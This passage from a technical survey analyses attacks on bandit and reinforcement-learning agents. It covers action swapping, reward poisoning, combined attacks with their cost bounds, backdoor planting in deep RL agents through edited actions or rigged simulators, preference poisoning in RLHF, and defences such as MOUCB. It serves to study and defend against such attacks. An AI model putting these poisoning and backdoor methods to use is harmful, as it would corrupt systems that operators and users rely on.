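The white-box bound is better here. Jin and colleagues proved that Q-learning with UCB bonuses can keep its regret to about √(H³SAT), which is 22 million for this run. With α = 1/10, this regret allows about 370 million non-target choices for a gap of 0.6 and 1.5 billion for a gap of 0.15, or 4% to 15% of all steps. Including constants and logarithmic factors would make these figures several times larger.

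The search term is large mostly because the attacker's margins are wide. At the first step of an episode, the later rewards can add up to 9 and their weight can approach e, so the margin after N samples is about 199/√N. Under the same half-gap condition as in the bandit attack, the attacker needs about 440,000 samples at this step to rule out an action that is 0.6 better than the worst, but only 680 at the last step. The attacker plays a suspect after only one non-target choice in ten, so collecting 440,000 samples takes about 4.4 million non-target choices. But in a billion episodes, the learner visits each of the ten states about 100 million times at each step, so the search had plenty of time to finish.

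A second experiment used a four-by-four grid with four obstacles, leaving 12 states. The learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for leaving the opposite corner, which returns it to the start. It also earns a reward of 1 for a special jump past the obstacles. The best policy uses the jump, while the target policy goes to the opposite corner as fast as possible without it. Liu and Lai again found that the cost and loss grew with log T for all three learners, and that LCB-H nearly matched the white-box attack.

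Strictly speaking, this grid violates the condition on the target policy, because every action in the far corner has the same result and no swap can make the learner prefer one of them. If the reported loss counted non-target choices in that cell, it would probably grow in proportion to T, so it presumably leaves them out. The violation doesn't hurt an attacker in practice, because the learner's choice in that cell has no effect.

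### Several learners and neural networks

Swaps become less reliable when several learners share an environment. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider learners that look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which none of them gains by deviating alone. The attacker has to make the target the only equilibrium that the learners can find. In some cases, even an attacker who knows everything about the environment cannot keep both the cost and the loss sublinear if it uses only swaps and chooses them based only on the current situation. Liu and Lai also give conditions under which such an attack works.

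Theorems 2 and 3 assume a table with one entry for every combination of state, action and step, and their bounds grow with the size of that table. Larger problems use neural networks instead, and the evidence for attacks on these is experimental. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) studies how to plant a backdoor, so that the trained agent does its job normally but takes one particular action whenever it sees a certain trigger, such as a pattern in its camera image. Some earlier backdoor attacks forced the agent to take the target action more often during training. The paper shows that this changes only what the learner explores and doesn't make the action look any better, because the learner records the action actually taken and its consequences.

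Like a swap, their own attack makes the recorded action differ from the played one, but it does so after the episode ends. The attacker searches the stored data for steps that led to high returns, adds the trigger to what the agent saw at those steps, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then credits the target action with the results of a better one, as it does in the exchange attack whenever it chooses the target. The attacker can edit only a limited share of the training steps. In several test environments, the agents learned to take the target action whenever they saw the trigger, and their performance on the normal task hardly suffered.

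In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker is a learning algorithm that only tries to lower a player's winnings at Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, and has no target policy. When the attacker could replace the player's action with another legal one without the player knowing, the player's average reward fell from −0.02 to −0.24. An attacker with the same amount of training that could instead remove actions from the player's options lowered the average to −1.01.

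## Attacks when the set of actions is continuous

The attacks described so far do not work when actions can take any value in a range, as prices, steering angles and brake forces can. LCB-H tries every non-target action at least once wherever it can, so with infinitely many actions it would never finish. A learner that chooses a steering angle will also almost never pick the attacker's exact target angle, so an attacker who accepts only that angle would have to swap the action at nearly every step.

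Suppose the delivery van's learner can choose any speed from 20 to 90 km/h on the open road, instead of only the 20, 60 and 90 km/h of the earlier example, and its reward is the speed divided by 100. An attacker who wants 60 km/h can settle for a target region, say every speed within 5 km/h of 60. The learner will then end up at 65 km/h, the best speed in the region, so the attacker loses some precision. But the region covers a seventh of the range, which makes it fairly easy to hit, and its best speed earns 0.45 more than the worst speed in the range, compared with 0.4 more for 60 km/h.

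The attacker still has to find the worst speed. Similar speeds earn similar rewards, so trying 40 km/h also gives information about 39 and 41. The attacker can therefore start by dividing the range into large intervals, then subdivide only those that seem to contain bad speeds.

### Bandits with a continuous range of arms

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits*, attacked a learner whose arms are points in a continuous set. The learner, HCT (high confidence tree), divides the set into a tree of smaller pieces. It computes an upper confidence bound for each piece, moves down the tree towards the most promising one, plays an arm there, and splits pieces it has tried often enough. The attack, LBT (lower bound tree), swaps arms so that HCT builds a distorted tree and keeps choosing the pieces that contain the target arm. The number of swaps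 is sublinear in T.

A companion paper, *Data Poisoning Attack to X-armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), steers HCT by corrupting its data, with total corruption of order T^α for some α between 0 and 1. That can be far more than the log T needed against UCB, but learners also have higher regret when actions are continuous. Even with one dimension and smoothly varying rewards, their worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), so any bound on the number of swaps derived from the learner's regret grows at least as fast.

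The paper on swaps also proposes a defence, RoHCT, a version of HCT for use against an attacker whose total cost has a known limit. RoHCT's regret depends on that limit and remains sublinear in T.

### A cliff around the target region

In 2024, Luo and colleagues moved on to reinforcement learning. Their white-box attack is the oracle attack with a target region. If the learner's action lies within a radius r of the target action, the attacker leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the attacker replaces it with the action that has the lowest Q-value under the best policy that stays inside the region. The condition on the target and the limit on swaps are the same as for the α-portion attack with α = 1, except that Δ_min is now the smallest lead of that best policy.

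Under this attack, the van's learner receives rewards between 0.55 and 0.65 for speeds in the region and 0.2 for every other speed. This creates two difficulties that do not arise with a short list of actions. First, regret guarantees for continuous actions usually assume that rewards change gradually, but here they drop by 0.35 or more at the edge of the region, so these guarantees no longer limit the number of swaps. Second, a learner that improves its choice by small adjustments gets no information about where the region is until it happens to choose a speed inside it.

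Luo and colleagues therefore let the learner run without attack for the first n₀ episodes. Without swaps, actions near the region earn rewards similar to those inside it, so the learner's early exploration is more likely to reach the region. The delay adds at most H·n₀ steps to the attack loss. In their experiments, the region covered at most about 6% of the possible actions in one dimension, 8% in two and 0.5% in five. They delayed the attack only in the five-dimensional case, for the first 50 or 100 of the 100,000 episodes.

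### How LCBT searches for the worst action

The black-box attack, LCBT (lower confidence bound tree), turns HCT's search upside down. The attacker keeps one tree of actions for each step of the episode. It also divides the states into M cells and treats all the states in a cell as alike. The attack runs as follows:

1. Each tree starts with the whole range of actions, split into two halves. The lower bounds of both halves are minus infinity.
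2. If the learner's action is in the target region, the attacker lets it through.
3. Otherwise, the attacker starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the child with the lower bound until it reaches a piece that it has not split. It plays that piece's representative action, for example the midpoint.
4. After the episode, the attacker updates the average for each piece it played. The new sample is the reward at that step, plus all later rewards if the learner stayed in the target region for the rest of the episode.
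5. It subtracts three margins from the average to get the piece's lower confidence bound. One covers the noise in the samples, one the differences between states in the same cell, and one the differences between actions in the same piece.
6. Once the noise margin is no larger than the margin for differences between actions, the attacker splits the piece in two, since more samples of the same action would add little.

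For a piece the attacker has already split, the bound is the larger of its own bound and the lower of its children's bounds.

The noise margin after N samples at step h is (H − h + 1) · √(ℓ / (2N)), where ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the length of the run. Suppose ℓ is 14, the van is on its last step, and every reward equals its mean. The two halves of the range are 20 to 55 km/h and 55 to 90 km/h, with midpoints of 37.5 and 72.5. Speeds in the same half differ in reward by at most 0.35, so the attacker splits a half once the noise margin falls below 0.35, which takes 58 plays. By the time it has played 37.5 km/h 58 times, it has played 72.5 only 15 times. It then splits the slower half and moves towards 20 km/h. It splits pieces at the next level after 229 plays, and those at the level below after 915.

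The attack can start before this search finishes. Even 37.5 km/h earns a reward of only 0.375, well below the 0.65 available in the target region, so the first rough guess already pushes the learner toward that region.

The samples in item 4 can be biased. LCB-H plays the target action after most non-target choices and corrects for this with weights, so its samples are right on average. LCBT does neither, and it drops all the later rewards whenever the learner leaves the region later in the episode. In the earlier example with three speeds, let q be the share of second steps in which the learner chooses medium speed. The attacker's samples then average 0.4 + 0.3q for the town centre and 0.3 + 0.6q for the motorway, whose true Q-values are 0.7 and 0.9. If q is below one third, the motorway looks like the worse road, and the attacker uses the wrong substitute.

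The error should fade as the learner starts choosing the target at later steps. No rewards follow the last step, so the attack works correctly there from the start. But the proof of the cost bound assumes that every sample is correct on average, which is true only if the learner stays in the region at all later steps.

### The cost bound, term by term

Theorem 2 of Luo and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of swaps is at most

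2 · (R + 2H²√(R · log(1/δ))) / (Δ_min − 2L) + 18 · M · H² · G · log(2MHn²/δ) / (Δ_min − 2L)².

R is the learner's dynamic regret, which must be sublinear, as for LCB-H. L is the margin that allows for differences between states in the same cell, and it must be less than half of Δ_min. Smaller cells reduce L but increase M, the number of cells to explore. G is the total number of pieces in the H trees at the end of the run.

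The term with R counts the swaps caused by the learner's slowness. The term with G counts the swaps needed for the search, and it is no longer logarithmic. In the experiments, the attacker halved one dimension of the action at a time, so with d dimensions the number of pieces per tree grows at most like n^(d/(d+2)). This is n^(1/3) for one dimension, n^(1/2) for two and n^(5/7) for five. As the number of dimensions grows, the search comes closer to needing swaps in a fixed share of the rounds.

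For the shortest experiment, with 300,000 steps, M = 16 and H = 10, the search term is at least 25 million swaps at δ = 0.05, more than eighty times the number of steps, even if the trees never grew beyond their first three pieces. As with LCB-H, the evidence that the attack works in practice comes from the measurements.

The bound also assumes that Q-values change gradually with the action and the state, and the attacker has to know how fast they change. That is substantial knowledge of the environment, although Luo and colleagues describe the attack as needing none.

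### Experiments on DDPG, PPO and TD3

Luo and colleagues attacked three widely used algorithms that train neural networks to choose continuous actions. They tested the attacks in three small simulated environments with ten steps per episode. In the first, a slider moves along a rail, earning more for longer moves and losing a point if it falls off. The target policy keeps it in the middle 70% of the rail. In the second, a vehicle on a square plane earns more the closer it is to the centre, while the target policy keeps it at least one unit away. The third is a five-dimensional version of the second.

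After training, Luo and colleagues put each learner in 100,000 states that the target policy had visited and counted how often its action fell in the target region:

| Environment | Learner | Training steps | White-box attack | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 400,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider | PPO | 400,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | DDPG | 800,000 | 77.5% | 70.7% |
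| Vehicle, two dimensions | TD3 | 800,000 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | DDPG | 800,000 | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | TD3 | 800,000 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

Under both attacks, the number of swaps grew more slowly than the number of steps. After some exploration, LCBT came close to the white-box attack. Attacking TD3 took fewer swaps than attacking DDPG, which Luo and colleagues attribute to TD3 coping better with a changing environment. They plot swaps over time but do not give them as a share of all steps.

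The slider breaks the assumption of gradual change, because from position 0.5 an action of 0.25 takes it exactly to the end of the rail for a reward of 0.25, while a slightly larger action loses a point and ends the episode. LCBT still worked there. In five dimensions, the attacker divided the states into 59,049 cells, so in 100,000 episodes each cell came up fewer than twice on average at any given step. The attacker is unlikely to have identified the worst action in most cells, but the TD3 result suggests that a roughly chosen bad action is often enough.

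The percentages probably overstate the attack's effect on the vehicle. Far from the centre, the target policy and the best policy both drive straight towards the centre, so an unattacked learner would also score well in those states. Luo and colleagues compare rewards with and without the attack, but they don't report the percentages for attack-free training. They also don't test a simpler attack, such as replacing the action with a random one, which would show how much the tree search contributes.

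### Overriding actions in deep reinforcement learning

Attacks that plant a backdoor in a neural network also override actions during training. How they mislead the learner depends on which action goes into the learner's memory, the record of states, actions and rewards from which it trains.

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) forces the agent to take the target action in some of the steps where the trigger is present. As in the earlier attacks of this kind, forcing the target action does not make it look more rewarding, because the memory stores the action played. To do that, the attacker also replaces the action's reward with a high one. Agents trained with PPO took the target action in 87% to 100% of triggered states across nine tasks, but this is the combined result of forcing actions and replacing rewards.

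With continuous actions, a learner rarely tries the target action on its own. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls action tampering crucial for this reason, and *Angel or Demon* (2026) also notes that it strengthens such attacks. Ma and colleagues change the state, action and reward stored in the learner's memory, so the learner misattributes the feedback, as it does when an attacker swaps its action.

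The 2024 backdoor attack of Rathbun and colleagues also edits stored actions. In a simulated network-defence task, it made the agent take the target action in 93% of triggered states, compared with less than 5% without the edited actions. The attack works only with a finite list of actions, because it has to pick out the ones with the highest estimated value.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, the attack most similar to action manipulation, which is built into the simulator where an agent trains. The simulator neither observes nor changes the rewards. If the agent doesn't choose the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator carries out random actions for a while instead of the agent's own, and the agent attributes the poor results to its choices. If the agent does choose the target action, the simulator continues as if no trigger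 had appeared, so even a harmful action seems to have no bad consequences. Besides replacing actions, the simulator alters what the agent observes.

The attacker doesn't need to find the worst action, because random actions work as a penalty as long as they do worse than good ones. The penalty also lasts longer the further the agent's action is from the target, which gives the agent a hint about which direction to move. LCBT gives no such hint outside its target region. On three simulated robots with continuous actions, PPO agents came close to the target action in 92% to 98% of triggered states, and TD3 agents in more than 99%. The trigger appeared in 1% of the training steps, and with PPO the simulator played random actions in another 0.2% to 2%. The attacked agents performed their normal tasks about as well as agents trained without the attack.

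## Swapping actions compared with changing rewards

An attacker can steer a learner onto a target arm by poisoning rewards or by swapping actions. In bandits, poisoning rewards gives the attacker far more control over the learner's records, and it can promote with little manipulation arms that swapping can promote only with a great deal. In reinforcement learning the comparison is less one-sided, because swapping an action also changes which state comes next.

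### What the learner ends up recording

In the three-arm example, arms A, B and C have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the noise is σ = 0.1, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B. An attacker who swaps actions can push the learner's average for A no lower than 0.2, the mean of C. An attacker who changes rewards can report values such as 0.4, 0 or −50 for A.

The reward poisoner also has less to find out. A swapper needs to know which arm is worst, but the attack that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB needs only the target's mean. Whenever the learner chooses another arm, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the learner's average for that arm down to

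μ̂_B − 2·CB(N_B) − Δ₀.

Here μ̂_B is the average of the target's N_B rewards so far, CB is the same margin as in the LCB attack, and Δ₀ is a lead that the attacker picks. The learner soon chooses B nearly all the time, so the attacker quickly gets a precise estimate of B's mean. An attacker that changes rewards also sees each reward before deciding how much to subtract, so it can cancel out the noise. An attacker that swaps actions can't do this, because it must choose the swap before the reward is drawn.

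A cruder reward poisoner could subtract the same amount from every non-target reward. This works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap to the target. For example, subtracting 0.25 would leave A at 0.55, still ahead of B.

The two attacks also differ in what readers see. If a news site's learner picks headline A and an attacker swaps it for C, the reader sees C. If the attacker instead deletes the reader's click on A, the reader has still seen the headline the learner picked, and readers see nothing unusual until the corrupted rewards change the learner's choices.

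### Converting swaps into reward changes

Liu and Lai count the rounds in which the attacker swaps the action, while papers on reward poisoning add up the absolute changes to the rewards. In the three-arm example, the rough count of 9σ² log T / Δ² for an apparent lead of Δ gives 14 swaps in a million rounds. Each swap lowers the recorded reward by 0.6 on average, so the total reward change is about 8.3.

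A reward poisoner could produce the same records by subtracting 0.6 from A's reward 14 times, but larger subtractions are cheaper. Suppose the attacker lowers A's apparent mean to a distance ε below B's. Each change then costs 0.3 + ε, and the total is about

(0.3 + ε) · 9σ² log T / ε².

The changes to the rewards total 8.3 for ε = 0.3 and 3.1 for ε = 0.6, because doubling the lead makes each change 1.5 times as large but cuts the number of changes to a quarter. At ε = 3σ√(log T), or about 1.1, one change is enough, because an arm that the learner has tried once never has a bonus above 1.1 in this run. If that arm's recorded reward is about −0.6, the learner never returns to it. The total change is then 1.4.

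Jun and colleagues found this effect in their own attack. With a fixed Δ₀, the total change grows with log T. With Δ₀ proportional to σ√(log T), it grows only with √(log T), but the attacker has to know the length of the run in advance. They left open whether an attacker without that knowledge could also achieve √(log T) growth.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an attacker who changes rewards can steer UCB to a target arm with a total change of order √(log T), apart from factors of order log log T. After the learner's n-th choice of any other arm, the attacker lowers that arm's average to at least 3σ · 1.1ⁿ below the target's. The arm's exploration bonus is never more than 3σ√(log t), so the learner cannot return to it once 1.1ⁿ exceeds √(log t). The learner therefore chooses each non-target arm at most 14 times in a million rounds and 15 times in ten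 million.

No reward-poisoning attack on UCB can do much better. If the learner has chosen the better arm N times by the end, the attacker must have lowered that arm's average reward by the gap plus part of its exploration bonus. The total change to the rewards is therefore at least of order N · gap + σ√(N log T), which is smallest when N is 1.

Misleading the ε-greedy learner takes a larger total change in rewards. It explores at random, so it keeps returning to A however bad A's record looks. If its exploration rate falls as 1/t, it pulls A on the order of log T times. The attacker must lower the rewards from those pulls by at least the gap on average, so the total change grows with log T. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2024) extended the √(log T) attack to Thompson sampling, which LinTS builds on, and proved a matching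 lower bound.

Reward poisoning also works on learners built for adversarial bandits, where the rewards need not follow a fixed distribution. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any such learner with sublinear regret choose the target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total change to the rewards again grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

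### When rewards have to stay in a valid range

A recorded reward of −0.6 would be conspicuous, and it is impossible on a site that records a click as 1 and no click as 0. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires every reported reward to lie between 0 and 1. Its attacker reports 0 whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, and needs no knowledge of the arms or the learner to do so. In the example, A appears to have a mean of 0, the learner drops it after about five tries, and the changes to A's rewards add up to 4.0.

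Rangi and colleagues also prove that an attacker cannot get below order log T against UCB under this restriction. Their version of UCB uses the bonus √(8 log t / N), which suits any rewards between 0 and 1. Whatever rewards it records, it chooses every arm at least log(T/2) times, or at least 14 times in a million rounds, provided the run is long enough (about 36,000 rounds with three arms). An arm tried at most log t times has a bonus of at least √8, or about 2.8, and its average can't be negative, so it scores at least 2.8. An arm chosen all the time scores barely more than 1, so the learner goes back to the neglected arm.

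Over T rounds, the learner collects at least on the order of log T rewards from the best arm. If the attacker's changes to the rewards add up to less than that order, their effect on the arm's average shrinks to zero as T grows. The learner still recognizes the best arm, and its regret stays sublinear.

A swapper is like a reward poisoner whose lowest permitted value is the worst arm's mean instead of 0, and its attack cost is also of order log T. The swapper is worse off because it has to find this minimum, which is usually higher than 0. In the example, B's mean is 0.3 above the swapper's minimum and 0.5 above the reward poisoner's, so the learner tries A 14 times under swapping and five times under reward poisoning.

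The floor matters most when the attacker wants to promote C. C is itself the worst arm, so a swapper also has to swap some of C's own plays. A bounded reward poisoner still has a lead of 0.2 to work with. These are the rough counts for a million rounds:

| Attack on UCB | Target B | Target C, the worst arm |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 14 swaps, worth a reward change of 8.3 | 36,000 swaps, worth about 20,000 |
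| Rewards changed, but kept between 0 and 1 | 5 rounds, total change 4.0 | 62 rounds, total change 40 |
| Rewards changed without limit | 1 round, total change 1.4 | 2 rounds, total change 3.1 |

When rewards are clicks, σ is about 0.5 and the first two counts for B rise 25-fold. The attacker who swaps actions makes about 345 swaps, while the one who changes rewards deletes about 100 clicks. When feedback has only two values, the total change equals the number of changed entries. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* counts changes this way when an attacker flips people's recorded preferences between two answers.

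### Two states in which neither method is enough

The reward poisoner's advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning because it can't stop an action from leading to a good state. In their reinforcement learning paper, Rangi and colleagues show that reward poisoning and action manipulation can each fail when used alone. Their example has two states and two-step episodes. In each state, the learner can stay or move to the other state, and the attacker wants it to stay in both. The last column of the table gives the total reward for an episode in which the learner makes the row's choice first and then stays.

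| State | First choice | Reward | Next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay (target) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Leave | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Stay (target) | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Leave | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Rangi and colleagues let the attacker interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy, which keeps the total amount of manipulation from growing in proportion to T.

Suppose the learner leaves state 1 at the first step. A reward poisoner can report a reward of 0 instead of 1, but it can't change the 0.6 that the learner then earns by staying in state 2, because staying is the target action. The total observed reward is 0.6 for leaving and 0.5 for staying, so the learner leaves.

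An attacker who swaps actions can change the learner's choice to leave into staying, which gives the learner 0.5, the same as following the target. If the attacker doesn't change the choice, the learner gets 1.6, so neither option makes staying look better than leaving.

For swaps, this agrees with Liu and Lai's condition on the target. Staying in state 1 is the worst choice, at 0.5 against 1.6, and the same is true in state 2 and at the second step. The example looks harder than the bandit whose target is the worst arm, but it is a version of the same problem.

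This result depends partly on the ban on interfering with the target's own steps. Without the ban, a swapper could turn a small and shrinking share of the learner's choices to stay into leaving, and by the same argument as for the worst arm, this would succeed with a sublinear number of swaps. A reward poisoner could instead lower the 0.6. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner that has settled on staying rarely sees state 2, so the attacker has to change few rewards. If many episodes start in state 2, the attacker has to change rewards in each of them.

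The restriction to rewards between 0 and 1 also matters, because without it the attacker could make staying in state 1 look better by reporting any reward below −0.1 for leaving. Rangi and colleagues use this in an attack for unbounded rewards that changes only the rewards. Because the attacker doesn't know where each action leads, it estimates the range of the mean rewards and gives every non-target action a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the learner could gain in the remaining steps. If it knew the means in the example, it would report slightly less than −0.5 for leaving state 1. The total change to the rewards is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, against any learner whose regret is of that order.

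### Playing the target action and reporting zero

An attacker who can both swap actions and change rewards does not need rewards to be unbounded. In the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues, whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker plays the target action instead and reports a reward of 0.

With the swap, every action leads to the same next state, so a learner that departs from the target gains nothing later and loses the target action's reward at the current step. In the example, staying twice in state 1 earns 0.5, and leaving at one of the two steps appears to earn 0.25. The attacker doesn't need to find the worst action or know anything about the environment. The target can be the worst policy, as long as each of its actions has a positive mean reward.

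The learner's regret guarantee again limits the cost. Each non-target choice loses at least μ_min, the smallest mean reward of any target action, so

number of non-target choices ≤ R(T) / μ_min.

Each of these choices requires one swap and one reward change of at most 1. For the delivery van, whose target policy earns at least 0.2 at every step, the limit is 5·R(T). The limit for the white-box attack that uses only swaps is 10·R(T), because the target's smallest lead over the worst action is 0.1. LCB-H halves that lead in episodes of two steps, so its limit is 20·R(T), not counting its search.

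For a learner with regret of order √T, the combined attack therefore requires manipulation of order √T, again leaving out logarithmic factors. To show that no attack can succeed with less against all such learners, Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, an algorithm that Chen, Du and Jamieson designed for corrupted environments. Its regret is of order √T + C², where C is the total amount of manipulation. If C grows more slowly than √T, C² grows more slowly than T, and the regret stays sublinear. But a learner that followed a suboptimal target in most episodes would have regret proportional to T, so an attack that works on BARBAR-RL requires manipulation of at least order √T.

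This limit applies to attacks that must work on every learner with regret of order √T. Some learners, such as UCB-H, are easier to attack. UCB-H's regret grows only logarithmically when the gaps between actions are fixed. The combined attack creates such gaps, so its cost against UCB-H is also logarithmic.

### Several learners at once

When several learners share an environment, the attacker has to make the target policy their only equilibrium. Liu and Lai use a game with two agents, one state and one step to prove that swapping actions alone can fail. Each agent earns 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one defects and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. Every other outcome is better for both agents, so the attacker would have to swap actions in a fixed share of the rounds in which both choose to defect, and the number of swaps would grow in proportion to T.

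The two-step example against reward poisoning is more convincing than the one with two states, because it doesn't rely on forbidding the attacker to change the target's rewards. The target is for both agents to defect at both steps. If both defect at the first step, each earns 0.2, and the game moves to a poor state with probability 0.9 and to a rich state with probability 0.1. If either cooperates, these probabilities are reversed. Defecting at the second step earns 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich one.

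Following the target is worth 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.38 to each agent. An agent that cooperates once and then defects expects 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 from the second step alone, so even if the attacker reports 0 for the first step, cooperating still looks far better than following the target. Lowering the rewards in the rich state or raising those in the poor one would help, but the agents visit both states regularly while following the target, so the attacker would have to keep changing rewards. Because the argument relies on only one agent deviating, a bounded reward poisoner would also fail against a single learner in a problem with the same numbers.

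Liu and Lai also give conditions under which each method works alone. For swaps, every state and step must have a joint action that is worse for every agent than the target joint action. When any agent deviates from the target, the attacker plays this worse action some of the time and the target the rest of the time. With two agents, it plays the target with probability 3/4 if one agent deviates and 1/2 if both do, so each agent gains by returning to the target.

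In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome can be worse than the target for both players, so no target meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because in a one-step zero-sum game an attacker could respond to each player's deviation with an outcome that is bad for that player.

For reward poisoning with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is that the target's reward at each step exceeds the number of remaining steps times the gap between the highest and lowest mean rewards. Lowering the reward at one step can then outweigh everything an agent might gain later. The condition is very restrictive in long episodes. At the first of ten steps, for example, it requires all the mean rewards to lie within 1/9 of one another.

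The mixed attack needs neither condition. It handles each agent separately. When an agent chooses a non-target action, the attack replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. If each of m agents has regret of at most R(T), the expected loss is at most m·R(T)/μ_min and the expected cost is at most twice that. Liu and Lai tested the attack for ten million episodes on the two-step game, with agents running V-learning, a standard algorithm. When the target was always to defect, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew sublinearly, while those of swaps alone and of reward poisoning alone grew linearly. When the target was to cooperate except in the rich state, all three attacks had sublinear cost and loss.

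An attacker may also want a result without knowing which policy produces it. In Liu and Lai's method, the attacker controls all the agents' actions for the first n^(2/3) of the n episodes and reports a reward of 1 every time. It uses these episodes to find a good target policy, then runs the mixed attack. The attack's cost and loss are of order n^(2/3). In a simulation of three robots collecting empty cans, the attacker tried either to raise the first robot's rewards or to lower those of the other two. It did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the target policy from the start.

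### Where an attacker could get in

Outsiders can often tamper with rewards more easily than with actions. On a website, rewards such as clicks and reviews come from the public, so anyone with enough accounts can add fake ones without breaking into anything. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that injecting fake feedback is more realistic than changing rewards by any amount in any round, and shows that fake feedback within the valid range can still steer a learner at sublinear attack cost.

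An attacker who swaps actions has to intercept a decision between the service that chooses an arm and the service that displays it. An attacker who changes rewards in the same system has more opportunities. Jun and colleagues point out that this attacker can change rewards when the system matches each one with the arm the learner chose, or when it sends the matched data to the module that updates the learner. Neither step has to happen while a reader is waiting for a page.

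A black-box attacker that swaps actions must also observe the rewards to find the worst arm. An attacker that reports a reward of 0 for every non-target arm only needs to know whether the learner chose the target. The combined attack requires the least knowledge, but it is the hardest to set up because the attacker must control both the actions and the rewards.

The browser extension that alters ranked lists would make its swaps on the user's screen. Liu and Lai mention applying a physical force to a vehicle instead of altering its control signal. Rangi and colleagues suggest that poachers might interfere with drones that patrol a conservation area, falsifying both the drones' actions and the reported results. Attacks on such machines require physical proximity or access to the machine or its radio link.

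None of these papers documents a real attacker who swapped the actions of a deployed learner. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and their experiments ran in simulations or on recorded ratings. The closest real case they cite is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) uses Tay as an example of data poisoning, because a coordinated group of Twitter users got it to produce racist posts. Those users fed Tay bad data but did not replace its actions.

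### Changing the context instead

In a contextual bandit, an attacker can also change what the learner sees before it chooses. On the news site, the attacker could present an opera lover as a football fan. The site would then show the football report and credit the reward to the right item but the wrong kind of reader. Telikani and Gandomi call this the hardest attack to carry out, because the attacker has to act before it knows what the learner will choose. Their attacker sees the contexts and the learner's choices but not the rewards. It uses these to train its own model of the learner, then uses the model to find small changes to the context that alter the choice. The attacker's effort is measured by the total size of these changes. In tests on three real datasets, the learner's regret was up to 2.8 times as high as under earlier attacks. The proven damage grows in proportion to the number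 of attacked rounds. An attacker who swaps actions or poisons rewards can do much more damage with each intervention, because a few early ones change the learner's estimates of the arms.

The table compares the attacks. The costs for reinforcement learning leave out logarithmic factors where they are of order √T.

| Channel | What the attacker controls | Unit of cost | Reachable targets | Order of cost |
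|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, bandit | Which arm's genuine reward the learner gets | Swapped rounds | Any arm; the worst one only at a much higher cost | log T against UCB; T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3) for the worst arm |
| Swaps, reinforcement learning | Which action produces the reward and next state | Swapped steps | Policies that are nowhere the worst choice | log T against UCB-H; otherwise depends on the learner's regret |
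| Bounded rewards, bandit | Any reward in the valid range | Total reward change | Any arm with a mean above the lowest valid reward | log T against UCB |
| Unbounded rewards, bandit | Any number | Total reward change | Any arm | √(log T) against UCB and Thompson sampling; log T against ε-greedy |
| Bounded rewards, reinforcement learning | Any reward in the valid range, but not the next state | Total reward change | Only some policies | Depends on the learner's regret |
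| Unbounded rewards, reinforcement learning | Any number, but not the next state | Total reward change | Any policy | √T |
| Swaps and bounded rewards together | The next state and the reward | Swapped steps plus total reward change | Any policy whose actions all have positive mean rewards | √T |
| Context | What the learner sees before choosing | Total change to the context | Any arm that a small enough change can make the learner choose | Proven damage proportional to the number of attacked rounds |

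## Learning algorithms that allow for a budget of swaps

The attacks on UCB succeed because the learner gives up on an arm after only a few disappointing rewards. A more cautious learner can withstand a limited number of swaps, even if it cannot check which arm produced each reward. Suppose the attacker swaps at most A rounds in the whole run, and let D again be the difference between the best and worst mean rewards. One swap changes the expected value of one recorded reward by at most D. If the learner has chosen an arm N times, the swaps have therefore shifted that arm's average by at most

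A·D / N.

In the ten-arm setting, with means from 1.0 down to 0.1, 100 swaps can move the average reward of an arm that has been chosen 100 times by 0.9, from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Once the arm has been chosen 10,000 times, the same swaps can move its average by only 0.009.

### The MOUCB algorithm

Liu and Lai built MOUCB, short for maximum offset UCB, on this bound. The learner knows an upper limit A on the number of swaps and adds the largest possible shift to each arm's score. It doesn't know D, however, and has to estimate it from averages that the attacker may already have distorted. The algorithm runs as follows:

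1. The learner chooses every arm 2A times.
2. After that, it chooses the arm i with the highest score μ̂ᵢ + β(Nᵢ) + (2A/Nᵢ)·G.

Here β(N) = √((2σ²K/N) · log(π²N²/(3δ))) is the margin for noise. G, the learner's estimate of the distance between the best and worst arms, is the largest value of μ̂ᵢ − μ̂ⱼ + β(Nᵢ) + β(Nⱼ) over all pairs of arms.

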